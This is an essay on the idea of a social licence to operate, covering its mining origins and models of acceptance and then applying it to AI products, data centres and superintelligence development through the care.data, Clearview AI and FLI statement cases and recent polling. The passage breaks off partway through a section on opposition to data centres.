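# Social licence as a basis for the legitimacy of AI, and what it requires of developers

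## What is a social licence, and where does the idea come from?

A social licence is the continuing acceptance or approval of an activity by the people it affects. It is not a formal permit, and the people who give it can withdraw it. The idea developed in mining, chemicals and forestry, where companies that had all the required permits could still face protests, blocked expansions and hostile neighbours. People have since applied it to banks, farms and wind power, and more recently to artificial intelligence (AI) products, the data centres that run them, and the development of more capable AI systems.

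The full phrase is "social licence to operate". In *Conceptualising social licence to operate*, a review of the literature, Stuart, Bond and colleagues (2023) point out that almost every project affects many groups with different norms and expectations, and that each group can accept the project to a different degree. A mining company, for example, can have different standing with farmers, shopkeepers and people downstream, and its standing with each can change. This makes "licence" in some ways a poor metaphor, because a driving licence comes from one authority and a person either has it or lacks it.

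Writers disagree on what a social licence is. Most mean ongoing acceptance by communities or by "stakeholders", the people and groups with an interest in what a company does. Others mean that a company meets society's expectations beyond what the law demands, and a few mean the process of engagement itself. A company that holds forty public meetings and persuades nobody might still claim a social licence under the last definition, but it has none under the first. Stuart and colleagues use an early, broad definition by Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, two consultants to the mining industry, who describe a social licence as the level of approval that a project gets from its stakeholders.

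### Permits, good works and consent

A legal licence is permission granted by a law or a regulator, with explicit conditions that a known authority enforces. *The Social Licence to Operate and Coal Seam Gas Development* (Williams and Walton, 2013) explains that the conditions of a social licence are tacit and differ from place to place. They also shift as people live with an operation and change their minds about it. Some writers add a political licence, meaning a government's backing for a project because it serves the state's development plans. A mine can have a valid permit and the minister's support but no social licence from the people living in the valley below it.

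Corporate social responsibility is easy to confuse with a social licence. The term covers what a company does about its effects on society and the environment, usually beyond its legal duties. *On granting a social license to operate* (Kleene, 2020), a master's thesis on a Portuguese mine, lists five dimensions from a widely used definition: the environment, society, the economy, dealings with stakeholders, and voluntary action. All five describe the company's conduct, whereas a social licence is other people's response to that conduct. A company can therefore pay for good school grants and still not get a social licence. Some companies now pursue a social licence as part of their responsibility strategy, which makes the two a little harder to tell apart, but they don't control what their neighbours think of them.

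Free, prior and informed consent is a more demanding idea, which writers on social licence connect above all with the rights of Indigenous peoples. A community must be able to say yes or no without pressure, before the work starts, and with a proper understanding of what the project involves. Stuart and colleagues cite one author who defines social licence as this right, extended to other affected groups and lasting for the life of the project. Most uses of the term ask for much less. A company can seek a social licence after it has started work, and nobody has to ask the community for its consent. This matters most for people with little power. If a social licence only means that nobody has managed to stop the work, poor or divided communities have no way to withdraw it, so several writers want to build consent into the concept.

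### The search for the first use

Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, shows that the phrase is older than two accounts of its origin suggest. The standard account is that Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, coined it in March 1997. Cooney has said so himself, and many academic papers repeat the claim. A rival account traces the phrase to an October 1996 article by Henson Moore in the magazine of the Paper Industry Management Association.

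What made Vanclay suspicious was that Moore had used the phrase without explaining it, as if readers already knew it. When Vanclay wrote to ask, in 2018, Moore answered that he had not invented it and did not recall where it came from. Searches of digitised books, theses and newspapers then turned up three earlier uses. Florence Hamrick, who received a doctorate in education in May 1996, wrote in the thesis that a shared understanding of what colleges are for gives them something like a social licence. In June 1996 John Colligan, a regional director at Shell's exploration company, told an audience that a company could lose its social licence, and counted this among the indirect costs of doing business badly. And in August 1996 Don Argus, the managing director of National Australia Bank, said in a lecture that Australian banks had only a tenuous hold on theirs. Argus came close to a definition,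 too: the licence consisted of the trust that banks had built, the quality of their reputation, and whether people thought they added real value to communities. None of the three presented the phrase as new. (Social scientists had used "social licence" decades before, but for something else, the latitude that a community gives certain people, a drunk or a clown for instance, to misbehave.)

The idea of a social licence is older than the phrase. In January 1993 the Royal Society of Arts in London formally opened an inquiry, called Tomorrow's Company, into the sources of lasting business success. Its final report, published in June 1995, uses "licence to operate" fourteen times, never preceded by "social" and never defined. The phrase clearly meant, though, that companies had to keep the public's confidence in the legitimacy of what they did. The inquiry criticised "yesterday's companies" for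 still believing that the law adequately describes what the public will accept. Mark Goyder, who directed the inquiry, had explained the commercial reasoning in a March 1993 paper. He argued that business gets its licence from the community, and that a dissatisfied community may decide to regulate, so a business that acts first can avoid regulation.

In 2025 Goyder told Vanclay that he had probably heard the idea in 1992 from Bob Malpas, a former managing director of the oil company BP, who described it as current in the extractive industries. The British chemical company ICI had also set up a community team on Teesside in 1991, whose stated aims included protecting the company's licence to operate. In November 1996 a columnist in *Investors Chronicle* combined the two wordings by misquoting the Royal Society's inquiry as calling for a strong "social" licence to operate.

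Dated texts settle Vanclay's claims about where the phrase did not originate, but Vanclay's account of how it did arise and spread is less certain. Vanclay conjectures that the inquiry spread the idea around the world, and the link to Malpas rests on one man's memory of conversations more than thirty years earlier. We may never find out who coined the phrase.

Apart from Hamrick, the early users of the term ran companies or spoke for them, and they worried that public resistance could harm business by delaying production, hurting a company's reputation or bringing on stricter rules. Williams and Walton report the criticism that this outlook turned the community into a risk for the company to manage. This focus on business risk also left the meaning of the term rather open. In late 1997 the new chief executive of MacMillan Bloedel, a Canadian forestry company, wanted a forest strategy that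 would improve what he called its social licence. His managers could not find a definition, so they defined it themselves as meeting social expectations beyond the law.

An early use of the term dates from December 1996, when Jerry Ellis, the deputy chairman of the Australian mining company BHP, told a newspaper that any company needs a social licence, by which he meant broad community consent. He said BHP had made a mistake over the Ok Tedi river system in Papua New Guinea. The company had dealt with one community after another down a long river, but had not focused clearly enough on the people who lived where the sedimentation was worst. Ellis said BHP knew about the problem and talked to them, but had not listened carefully enough. After long litigation, BHP had settled with the landholders out of court in June 1996.

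In Ellis's account, the company had failed to win the acceptance of one group on one stretch of the river, though it believed that most of the others were on its side. He did not describe the problem as a missing permit. The legal and the social licence also diverged later, when BHP obtained a licence to mine diamonds in Canada's Northwest Territories after a two-year public review in which people from the Ok Tedi region had spoken against the company.

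### The pyramid

The usual names for degrees of acceptance come from a pyramid that Thomson and Boutilier published in 2011. It has four levels of support, with a boundary between each level and the next.

At the lowest level, people withhold the licence or have withdrawn it. The first boundary above that is *legitimacy*. According to Williams and Walton, people need only see some chance that the company will address their concerns and that they will get some benefit from the project. They then accept the project, though they may only be tolerating it. A company crosses the next boundary, *credibility*, by listening, keeping its promises, giving as well as taking, and dealing fairly. People then approve of the project. The last boundary, *trust*, separates approval from psychological identification, where people see their own future as tied to the operation's.

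For example, villagers living next to a planned quarry will withhold their support if they expect nothing but dust and lorries. If the company offers jobs and a hearing about the lorry routes, some of them will accept the quarry. If it then moves the lorries as promised, and responds in the same way to new complaints, acceptance may turn into approval. Identification would mean that villagers defend the quarry to outsiders as their own, which would be hard for a quarry to achieve.

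Boutilier and Thomson later recast the scheme as four perceptions that a person can have of a company:

- *Economic legitimacy*: the project offers me a benefit.
- *Socio-political legitimacy*: it is good for the region, respects the local way of life and is fair by our standards.
- *Interactional trust*: the company and its managers listen, respond, keep promises and return favours.
- *Institutionalised trust*: the company and the community's own organisations have a lasting regard for each other's interests.

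On this version, many people will accept a project if they have the first perception, that it benefits them. Most people who see no benefit for themselves will refuse, however well the company listens. Approval is less likely if either the second or the third perception is missing, and rare if both are. Identification is unlikely without the fourth.

Real communities are divided, which a pyramid obscures by showing the whole community moving up together. Williams and Walton wrote about coal seam gas in Queensland, where a farmer with gas wells on the property has quite different worries from a shop owner in town. They also suggest that where many companies drill in one region and the effects add up, it makes more sense to speak of a licence for the whole industry than for each firm. A careful company can then lose acceptance because of how another company behaves.

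People also move between levels. GISERA (2025), a research alliance that Australia's national science agency CSIRO founded with a gas company, compared surveys from the same Queensland gas region between 2014 and 2024. Since 2016, the share of residents who approve of the gas industry or "embrace" it has grown, and the share who reject or merely tolerate it has shrunk. The industry was in a different phase during each survey, with more or less activity at the wells, so part of the change may reflect that rather than anything the companies did to earn approval.

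### What predicts acceptance

Vanclay thinks nobody should try to measure a social licence, because the term is only a metaphor and what it describes keeps changing. Other researchers have tried, mostly by surveying people who live near mines.

Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*, followed opinion in an Australian mining region over time. They used path analysis, which fits several regressions together to separate a factor's direct link with an outcome from its indirect link through another factor, in this case trust. They looked at the harm residents thought the mine had done to social infrastructure (local services and facilities), the quality of residents' contact with company staff, and how fair residents found the company's procedures. All three had a significant effect on acceptance through residents' trust in the company.

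Kleene, who went over the same results, reports that a mine's impacts played little direct part in whether its neighbours accepted it. People seem to take the damage, and the way staff treat them, as evidence of what kind of company they are dealing with. Their acceptance seems to depend mostly on that judgement, rather than on weighing the damage against the wages.

Kleene was dissatisfied that Moffat and Zhang had measured impacts on a single scale from bad to good. A resident may welcome the new road and resent the higher rents, and one scale cannot record both. In the thesis, Kleene re-ran the model with separate scales for benefits and harms, using a 2017 survey of 403 people who lived within 45 kilometres of a mine in southern Portugal. The original pattern held, and benefits had more influence than harms.

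That last result needs some care because most respondents were content. They rated their acceptance of the mine at 8.18 out of 10 on average and its negative impacts at 2.89. Only 12 per cent gave an acceptance score of 5 or less, and about half said that the company had never contacted them. People with so few complaints cannot tell us much about how harm affects those who suffer it. Answers to the three questions about fair procedure were also not very consistent with each other, with a reliability of 0.54, when researchers usually look for 0.7 or more.

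Another survey, of 560 Australians in 11 regions with mines or gas developments, had results similar to Moffat and Zhang's. In *Company-community dialogue builds relationships, fairness, and trust leading to social acceptance* (2018), people with better experiences of dialogue reported stronger relationships with company staff and thought the industry's procedures fairer. Both were associated with greater trust, which was in turn associated with greater acceptance. These are correlations, and some of the influence may run the other way, because a person who already likes the mine may well remember the meetings as friendly.

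Across Australia, trust in mining and acceptance of it have changed slowly. CSIRO (2024) reported mean trust in the industry of 2.8 in 2014 and 3.1 in 2024. Mean acceptance was 3.6 in 2014 and 3.7 in 2024, with a dip to 3.5 in 2017. People can therefore continue to accept an industry that they trust only moderately. The fuller report of the survey, CSIRO (2024), again links trust closely to fair procedure, and finds that acceptance also depends on how far people think the benefits of mining outweigh its harms. Fair treatment and a visible benefit are recurring factors in this research, but it is less clear how much each matters where the harm is serious.

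Companies often judge whether people accept a project by whether anyone is making trouble, which is a worse guide than a survey asking people what they think. Stuart and colleagues distinguish a person's judgement of a project from what the person then does about it, and only the action can slow the project down. Someone who detests a mine but cannot afford a lawyer has no effect on its output. Vanclay draws the practical rule that a company cannot infer a social licence from the absence of protest, although open protest does show that it lacks one.

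### Two senses of legitimacy

The word "legitimacy", which recurs throughout this literature, has two senses. *Perceived legitimacy* is the belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holder has it and uses it rightfully. *Normative legitimacy* is whether the holder actually does. The first boundary of the pyramid concerns only perceived legitimacy, and the surveys in mining regions likewise record what people believe. Suppose that a smelter's owners hide tests showing lead in the town's wells, but hire locally, sponsor the football club and answer every letter. The townspeople may trust the company and approve of it, and a survey would find a strong social licence, but hardly anyone who knew about the tests would say that the company had a right to carry on. Conversely, a council might approve a wind farm after open hearings and with fair compensation, and the neighbours might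 turn against it because of a false rumour that it makes people ill. People judge a project by the information that reaches them, as Stuart and colleagues stress, and some of that information is wrong.

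## What would a social licence for AI permit?

A mine is one operation in one place, and its neighbours know roughly what they are accepting. It is less clear what people would be accepting with AI. They could give or refuse a social licence for using an AI product on them or their data, for building the data centres that run it, or for developing new systems that might cause a catastrophe. A patient who is glad to have software check an X-ray has not agreed to live near a data centre or to share the risk of a catastrophe.

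Most early writing on a social licence for AI dealt with products. The idea had already moved from mining to data, in a dispute over medical records in England.

### The care.data programme

The Health and Social Care Act 2012 created a national data centre, the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), with the power to collect identifiable records from general practitioners (GPs), England's family doctors. NHS England, which runs the health service there, planned to use this power for a programme called care.data. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) describes a design in which software would extract data every month from most routine consultations. NHS contracts required GP practices to hand over the data unless a patient had opted out. Most of the programme's six official aims concerned better and more open health care, but the last was to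 promote economic growth by making England the default place in the world for health research.

NHS England told patients about the plan in a leaflet sent to households in January 2014. It explained the benefits of sharing records but not the risks, although HSCIC had acknowledged a small risk that someone could re-identify patients with rare diseases. The leaflet also had no opt-out form. *Media content analysis of general practitioners’ reactions to care.data* cites a survey of 1,400 people in which only 23 per cent remembered getting the leaflet and 45 per cent did not understand the scheme. In the same survey work, 80 per cent of 600 GPs felt they did not know enough about the scheme.

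Some patients objected that they had told these things to their own doctor in confidence. Others wanted to know who would see the records, and worried about insurers and about companies making money from them. *You hoped we would sleep walk into accepting the collection* quotes a Lancashire GP whose patients liked the scheme when they thought it would help emergency doctors, but wanted to withdraw once they heard that non-medical people could see their records and pharmaceutical researchers might use them. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, wanted the scheme to include only patients who had opted in. In a poll of more than 400 GPs, 31 per cent said they would opt their patients out themselves if NHS England rejected this, which would have been unlawful.

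In February 2014 NHS England postponed the start from April to the autumn, saying that patients needed more time to learn about the benefits and their right to object (NHS England, 2014).

Carter and colleagues doubt that information was the main problem. They point out that people who join medical studies rarely rely on the details in the information sheet, but on cues that the whole enterprise is legitimate and will not exploit them. A leaflet that looked like junk mail was a poor cue. The scheme also departed from what patients expected of their GP, and talk of economic growth left people unsure that it served the public good. Carter and colleagues conclude that "legal authority does not necessarily command social legitimacy".

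Carter and colleagues take the term partly from the mining literature and partly from the sociologist Everett Hughes, who wrote in the 1950s about the licence that society gives certain occupations to carry out particular activities. *The social licence for data-intensive health research* credits them with introducing the concept to health data research. In 2006, without using the term, the Academy of Medical Sciences had already argued that the public would support more research on medical records than cautious regulators allowed. Carter and colleagues read this as a claim that the social licence was wider than the legal one, and care.data was a hard test of that claim.

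Carter and colleagues say a social licence needs an absence of exploitation, service of the public good, and reciprocity, starting with real two-way communication. Reasonable citizens who disagree with a decision should still be able to see it, and how it was made, as defensible. This is an interpretation of what went wrong with care.data, and nobody has tested whether better cues would have changed the outcome. The research behind it mostly concerns people who agreed to join a particular study, and they say it is unclear how far it applies to a whole population whose records are included by default.

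HSCIC also mishandled the opt-outs. About 700,000 people had asked it not to pass on data that identified them, but it kept doing so because, it said, it lacked the resources and processes to handle so many objections. Although the programme had a sound legal basis, the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, found that this breached the Data Protection Act (Digital Health, *Patient opt-outs actioned by January*, 2015). HSCIC stopped sharing the data of people who had opted out on 29 April 2016, according to HSJ's *HSCIC publishes fresh data on people opting out of Care.data*. By then more than 1.2 million people had opted out in this way, which HSCIC (2016) put at 2.2 per cent of England's patients.

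On 6 July 2016 a health minister told Parliament that NHS England had decided to close care.data. According to Hansard's *Written Statements* (2016), it did so because an independent review by Fiona Caldicott had proposed a consent and opt-out model that went further than the programme's own. The government remained committed to sharing health data and gave the work to another board.

About 98% of patients had not opted out when the programme closed, but so few remembered the leaflet that it would be wrong to count them as consenting. The objectors succeeded despite being a small minority. It seems to have mattered more that NHS England needed the GPs, who held the records and had their patients' trust, and that the GPs' organisations were among those asking for a delay.

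Something similar happened later with Foresight, an AI model meant to predict patients' future health. Researchers in London had trained it on de-identified NHS data from 57 million people and were testing it. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported that a joint committee of the BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners had not known that the training data included GP records collected for Covid-19 research. NHS England paused the project. In a statement by RCGP (2025), the college's chair wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data beyond its scope. A developer cannot assume that people who accept the use of their records against a pandemic also accept their use for other purposes.

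### Winning acceptance for AI products

In January 2020 *The New York Times* revealed that a little-known American company, Clearview AI, had gathered more than three billion images from the internet. It sold police forces, companies and universities software that matched faces against them. Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills (2022), in *Why AI Needs a Social License*, use the case to argue that AI can work as designed and still fail because the public does not accept it. Twitter, YouTube and Facebook told Clearview to stop. When the pandemic began, the company offered its software for contact tracing, but they say public anger over how it had obtained the photographs prevented its use. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-at-Scale Hinges on Gaining a ‘Social License’* opens with the same story.

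Clearview has survived, however. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found the US Bureau of Indian Affairs using it and seeking accounts for missing-person investigations. The bloggers Cushing and Masnick say US immigration enforcement also pays for it. The people in the photographs are not Clearview's customers, so they cannot hurt it by leaving, and the agencies that do buy from it are mostly content.

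Law is a more serious threat to the company. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company was contesting a fine from the UK's Information Commissioner and arguing that an order to delete data could end its business. Even in court, though, it is hard to represent everyone whose face is in a database. *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that a US appeals court threw out the company's settlement with a class of such people for this reason.

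The early proposals for a social licence would have asked different things of a company like this. Snyder Caron and Gupta (2020), in *The Social Contract for AI*, speak of a social contract, which arises when society has "sufficient consensus" to adopt a technology. They set four conditions:

- *A socially accepted purpose*, which the developer states in plain language before release and which respects human rights.
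- *A safe and responsible method*, with technical standards, for example, and a way for people to interrupt the system.
- *A socially aware level of risk*. They do not expect zero risk, but they do expect warnings, public information about how the developer tested the system, and compensation for harm.
- *A socially beneficial outcome*, after public discussion of who benefits.

They name facial recognition as a technology that urgently needs such discussion and warn against imposing AI on people in "stealth mode", so Clearview would have failed to gain a social licence at the first step. However, adoption does not necessarily show consensus. A council can adopt software to detect benefit fraud without the agreement of the claimants it flags.

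Candelon and colleagues, of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), emphasize trust. Their social licence has three parts. "Responsibility" means that people see the algorithms as fair and transparent. "Benefit" means that they think the advantages at least match the drawbacks. "Social contract" means that they trust the company with the technology and the data and expect it to answer for the system's decisions. By these criteria, Clearview might have passed on benefit during the pandemic, but it failed on trust because of how it had acquired the data.

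To win a licence, a company should take seven steps. It should explain drawbacks as well as benefits, make its systems explainable, build in ways for humans to override them, and manage risk. It should also retrain or relocate workers, educate staff and the public about AI, and help governments write the rules. *Society won't trust A.I. until business earns that trust* (Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills, 2022) gives a shorter version with five steps, beginning with identifying the stakeholders.

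Their rule for balancing stakeholders takes the lowest conditions of the least influential group as a threshold and the highest expectations of the most influential group as a ceiling. Managers then look for a point in between. At the delivery company DHL, which had introduced AI to sort pallets, the threshold was to help employees without replacing them and the ceiling was to maximise returns to shareholders. This may well be how such negotiations go, but the rule starts from the influence that people already have, and a person whose photograph Clearview has copied has almost none.

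Capasso and Umbrello (2023), in *Big Tech Corporations and AI*, apply Thomson and Boutilier's pyramid to the largest technology companies and call for more outside control. Companies would report on their commitments, and non-governmental organisations or other third parties would check whether they kept them. Designers and stakeholders would monitor a system throughout its life, and restrict or redesign it where necessary. Capasso and Umbrello also note that users rely on these companies so heavily that they tend to oppose regulating them, a problem that mining companies seldom have. Users' approval can therefore add to a company's power over everyone else, so it is a doubtful substitute for the approval of those affected.

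Capasso and Umbrello think it is an advantage that a social licence lets companies regulate themselves ahead of the law. In *Why Talking About Ethics Is Not Enough*, de Oliveira and Ruiz (2021) want financial technology start-ups to form an association and earn a social licence together. They also repeat warnings from the philosopher Luciano Floridi that apply here. A company can pick whichever principles suit what it already does, advertise its ethics instead of changing anything, or use a voluntary code to delay legislation.

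Much of this literature is advice to companies on how to win acceptance, and the most detailed advice comes from consultants. Candelon and colleagues disclose that some of the companies in their shorter article are past or current clients of BCG. They tell firms to expect society to refuse sometimes, and mention a plan from early in the pandemic to merge Europe's patient databases, which officials dropped. But none of the seven steps covers what a company should do after a refusal. Carter and colleagues had already distinguished a dialogue that can change a decision from a campaign to persuade the public to accept one that experts have already made.

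### Who can refuse?

How much influence affected people have over a product depends a good deal on whether they use it themselves. Users can cancel a subscription, and the company loses the revenue. People affected by someone else's use of the product need help from a doctor who holds the records, a platform, a regulator or a court. Without that help, they have to protest loudly. In August 2020, British school leavers protested against exam grades produced by an algorithm, and Candelon and colleagues recount that the government ended up advising universities to ignore those grades.

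Data centres are much more like mines. Most of the people who live with the noise, the building work and the demand for water and electricity are in one area, as are many of those who get construction jobs or tax revenue. They can organise and vote, and a planning board can withhold a permit. A refusal delays the developer, adds expense and may rule out the site. Residents can also bargain for a quieter cooling system or a contribution to the grid, and can see afterwards whether the company kept its word. Local consent is a good model for data centres, even if a refusal doesn't always stop construction. *Fortune* reported in May 2026 that builders had started on a data centre in Michigan weeks after the town voted it down.

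This model fails in almost every respect for the development of systems that might cause a catastrophe. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, or escaped human control, most of the victims would live in countries where the developer has no office. The town around the laboratory has no special claim to decide for them. It also has little to bargain over, because a company cannot keep a global risk away from the town's houses the way it can reroute lorries.

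A local refusal would also achieve little. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that a halt must cover all countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pact between the two countries would hold for perhaps a couple of years if it were not enforced elsewhere. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, and their figures are rough, but their general conclusion does not depend on the figures. Residents who block a data centre may slow AI development slightly, but the company can build in another county, and the residents were probably voting about water and noise rather than AI.

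Timing is also a problem for a social licence for AI. People normally withdraw a social licence after something has gone wrong, as the landholders on the Ok Tedi did, and the company then pays, apologises or leaves. This is bad for the people downstream, but it gives the next company a reason to behave better. After a large enough catastrophe there might be no next time, so people would have to accept or reject AI beforehand, without having lived with it.

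### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a proposal of this kind in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

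Under these terms, nobody may begin until the public has agreed. This resembles free, prior and informed consent, except that the public would decide as a whole and no single community would have a veto. The two conditions are independent. Scientists might agree that a system was safe while most people still did not want it, perhaps because they feared for their jobs or their freedom. The statement's preamble lists both concerns, along with human extinction.

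The best-known signatories listed in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and an adviser to the Pope on AI. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The total has since reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The range of signatories is impressive, but they selected themselves, so their signatures cannot show what the public as a whole would accept.

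The institute also commissioned a US poll, in which 64 per cent of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, inferred from the second figure that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because someone can want more regulation, or have no opinion, without rejecting the race.

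The statement leaves a lot open, including what it would prohibit. Its preamble describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In Hardin's press release for the same campaign, the threshold is outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, which is much lower. Russell, who signed, said the statement was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, reads it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* as ruling out any step with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about. A developer would need to know which interpretation applied before starting its next training run.

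Mowshowitz also reports the main objections. The policy analyst Dean Ball did not see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe", and thought that the global body needed to enforce it would be more dangerous than the statement's supporters admitted. Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice. I think both have a point. A demand can be reasonable before it is precise, but developers cannot meet a licence condition that nobody can check, and the public cannot enforce it.

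Scher and colleagues offer one precise version. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, fewer than some existing models needed, and track AI chips to enforce the limit. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely. The proposal spells out the safety condition but gives the public no obvious role, and the council in charge would at first consist of the two governments.

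"Strong public buy-in" is the vaguer of the two conditions. It could mean a majority in an opinion poll, a referendum, or votes in many parliaments, and the public could be American or worldwide. The signatories say when the prohibition may end, but not whether it would return if people withdrew their acceptance, as they can with a social licence.

They also do not say how the buy-in should come about. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, remembers hearing colleagues there say that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence), or people would get angry and not let them build it. A successful sales campaign could produce strong buy-in by almost any measure. But by the standard Carter and colleagues set after care.data, that buy-in would count as a social licence only if the public could also have said no.

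## Do AI developers have a social licence now?

More than a billion people use AI, yet polls in the United States and Britain keep finding more worry about it than enthusiasm. Neither is enough to show whether the public accepts AI developers, because the same person can like a chatbot, distrust the company that makes it and fight the data centre that runs it.

### What people tell pollsters

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Its report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that, of 3,488 adults surveyed in late June, 52 per cent were more concerned, 9 per cent were more excited and 37 per cent felt both equally.

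In 2021, only 37 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Almost all of the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT's release, and the share has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. (Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) records that the 2021 question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but a survey a year later with the present wording found 38 per cent.) Americans overall are about as worried as they were three years ago, despite headlines about a backlash. Among adults under 30, however, the share has risen from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent now.

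Answers are more lopsided on speed. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults, in which 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. YouGov (2026), polling with *The Economist*, found that 71 per cent answered "too fast" in early May and 65 per cent three weeks later, when the question was slightly different. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, in which 64 per cent took this view, including majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent).

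The September poll also had 8 per cent answering "too slowly", several times the share in the other polls. The question may explain the difference. It was about AI in the United States, and nearly everyone chose one of three answers, whereas 16 per cent of the February sample said they were not sure.

None of these questions was about whether people want AI development to stop, which is different from wanting it to slow down. In a Fox News poll, voters had to choose between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, though that answer commits them to little.

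Extinction is not the main worry either. Only 22 per cent of YouGov's respondents agreed that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built superintelligence, and half disagreed. Far more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (71 per cent in June, up from 64 per cent in 2024) or to make their personal information less secure (also 71 per cent, in February). But about eight in ten adults in the September poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Only about half felt that way about promoting innovation.

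Opinion in Britain is similar. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a June survey of 2,055 UK adults in which 52 per cent saw more risks than benefits in AI, up from 48 per cent in October 2023. Three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants, according to Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026), though YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that they are still far more popular than tobacco and gambling firms. This is only a little comfort for AI developers, because tobacco companies have plenty of customers and every permit they need, yet hardly anyone would say that they have society's approval.

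The United States may also be unusually worried about AI. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries they compare. An American majority against the pace of AI therefore does not imply a world majority, and an American developer may have better standing with its users abroad than with its neighbours at home.

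### Does using AI mean accepting it?

Forty-nine per cent of American adults use chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024, when the question was slightly different. About a quarter of adults use them every day. Thirty per cent of all adults told Gottfried and colleagues that chatbots help their productivity, and 5 per cent said chatbots hurt it. Since only half of adults use chatbots, that 30 per cent amounts to about six in ten users. AI developers can therefore argue that people choose their product every day and say it does them good. Mining companies could not make this argument, because people living near a mine seldom buy its ore.

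This is evidence of a benefit, but it isn't good evidence of consent. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened. If using AI meant accepting it, acceptance should have grown too. Some of the use is also hard to avoid. Six in ten Americans read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear whether or not they want them, and 70 per cent of the British adults in the King's College London survey thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI. Even a willing user agrees only to the product, not to the development of more powerful models.

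People do not depend on chatbots in any strong sense, so dependence does not explain why they use them. About half of American adults do not use chatbots at all, and 42 per cent of the British sample deliberately limit their use of AI, mostly over privacy and security. Thirty-eight per cent of employed Americans use chatbots for tasks at work, though, and presumably some of them would rather not. Dependence better describes AI that somebody else applies to people, such as a recruiter's screening software, because the people affected cannot opt out by cancelling a subscription.

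A third reading is that people approve of AI tools but distrust the companies that make them. The American data support this reading best. Many people find chatbots useful, but about six in ten adults are not confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly. This reading would also explain why years of good experiences with the tools have not improved opinions of the industry.

Even so, some of the hostility is towards the technology. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports a YouGov survey in which 42 per cent of British adults would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could. The figure was 55 per cent among those aged 18 to 24, although young people are among the heaviest users. Yet YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half the population uses the technology weekly.

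A person can use something every week and still wish it did not exist. A student may write essays with a chatbot because the rest of the class does, and a freelance translator may use one because clients now expect the lower price. Both might vote to abolish chatbots, but giving them up alone would put them at a disadvantage. The polls do not test this explanation directly, but it fits the February survey, in which 40 per cent of Americans expected AI to be bad for society and 16 per cent expected it to be good. The gap was much narrower when they were asked about themselves (31 against 23 per cent). However, YouGov has found on many other topics that Americans are more hopeful about their own lives than about other people's, so part of the difference probably has nothing to do with AI.

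### The fight over data centres

Americans have refused AI most clearly in their opposition to data centres. In the late May poll, 60 per cent would oppose building one in their community and 24 per cent would support it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*, cites a Gallup poll released in May in which seven in ten were opposed, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed.

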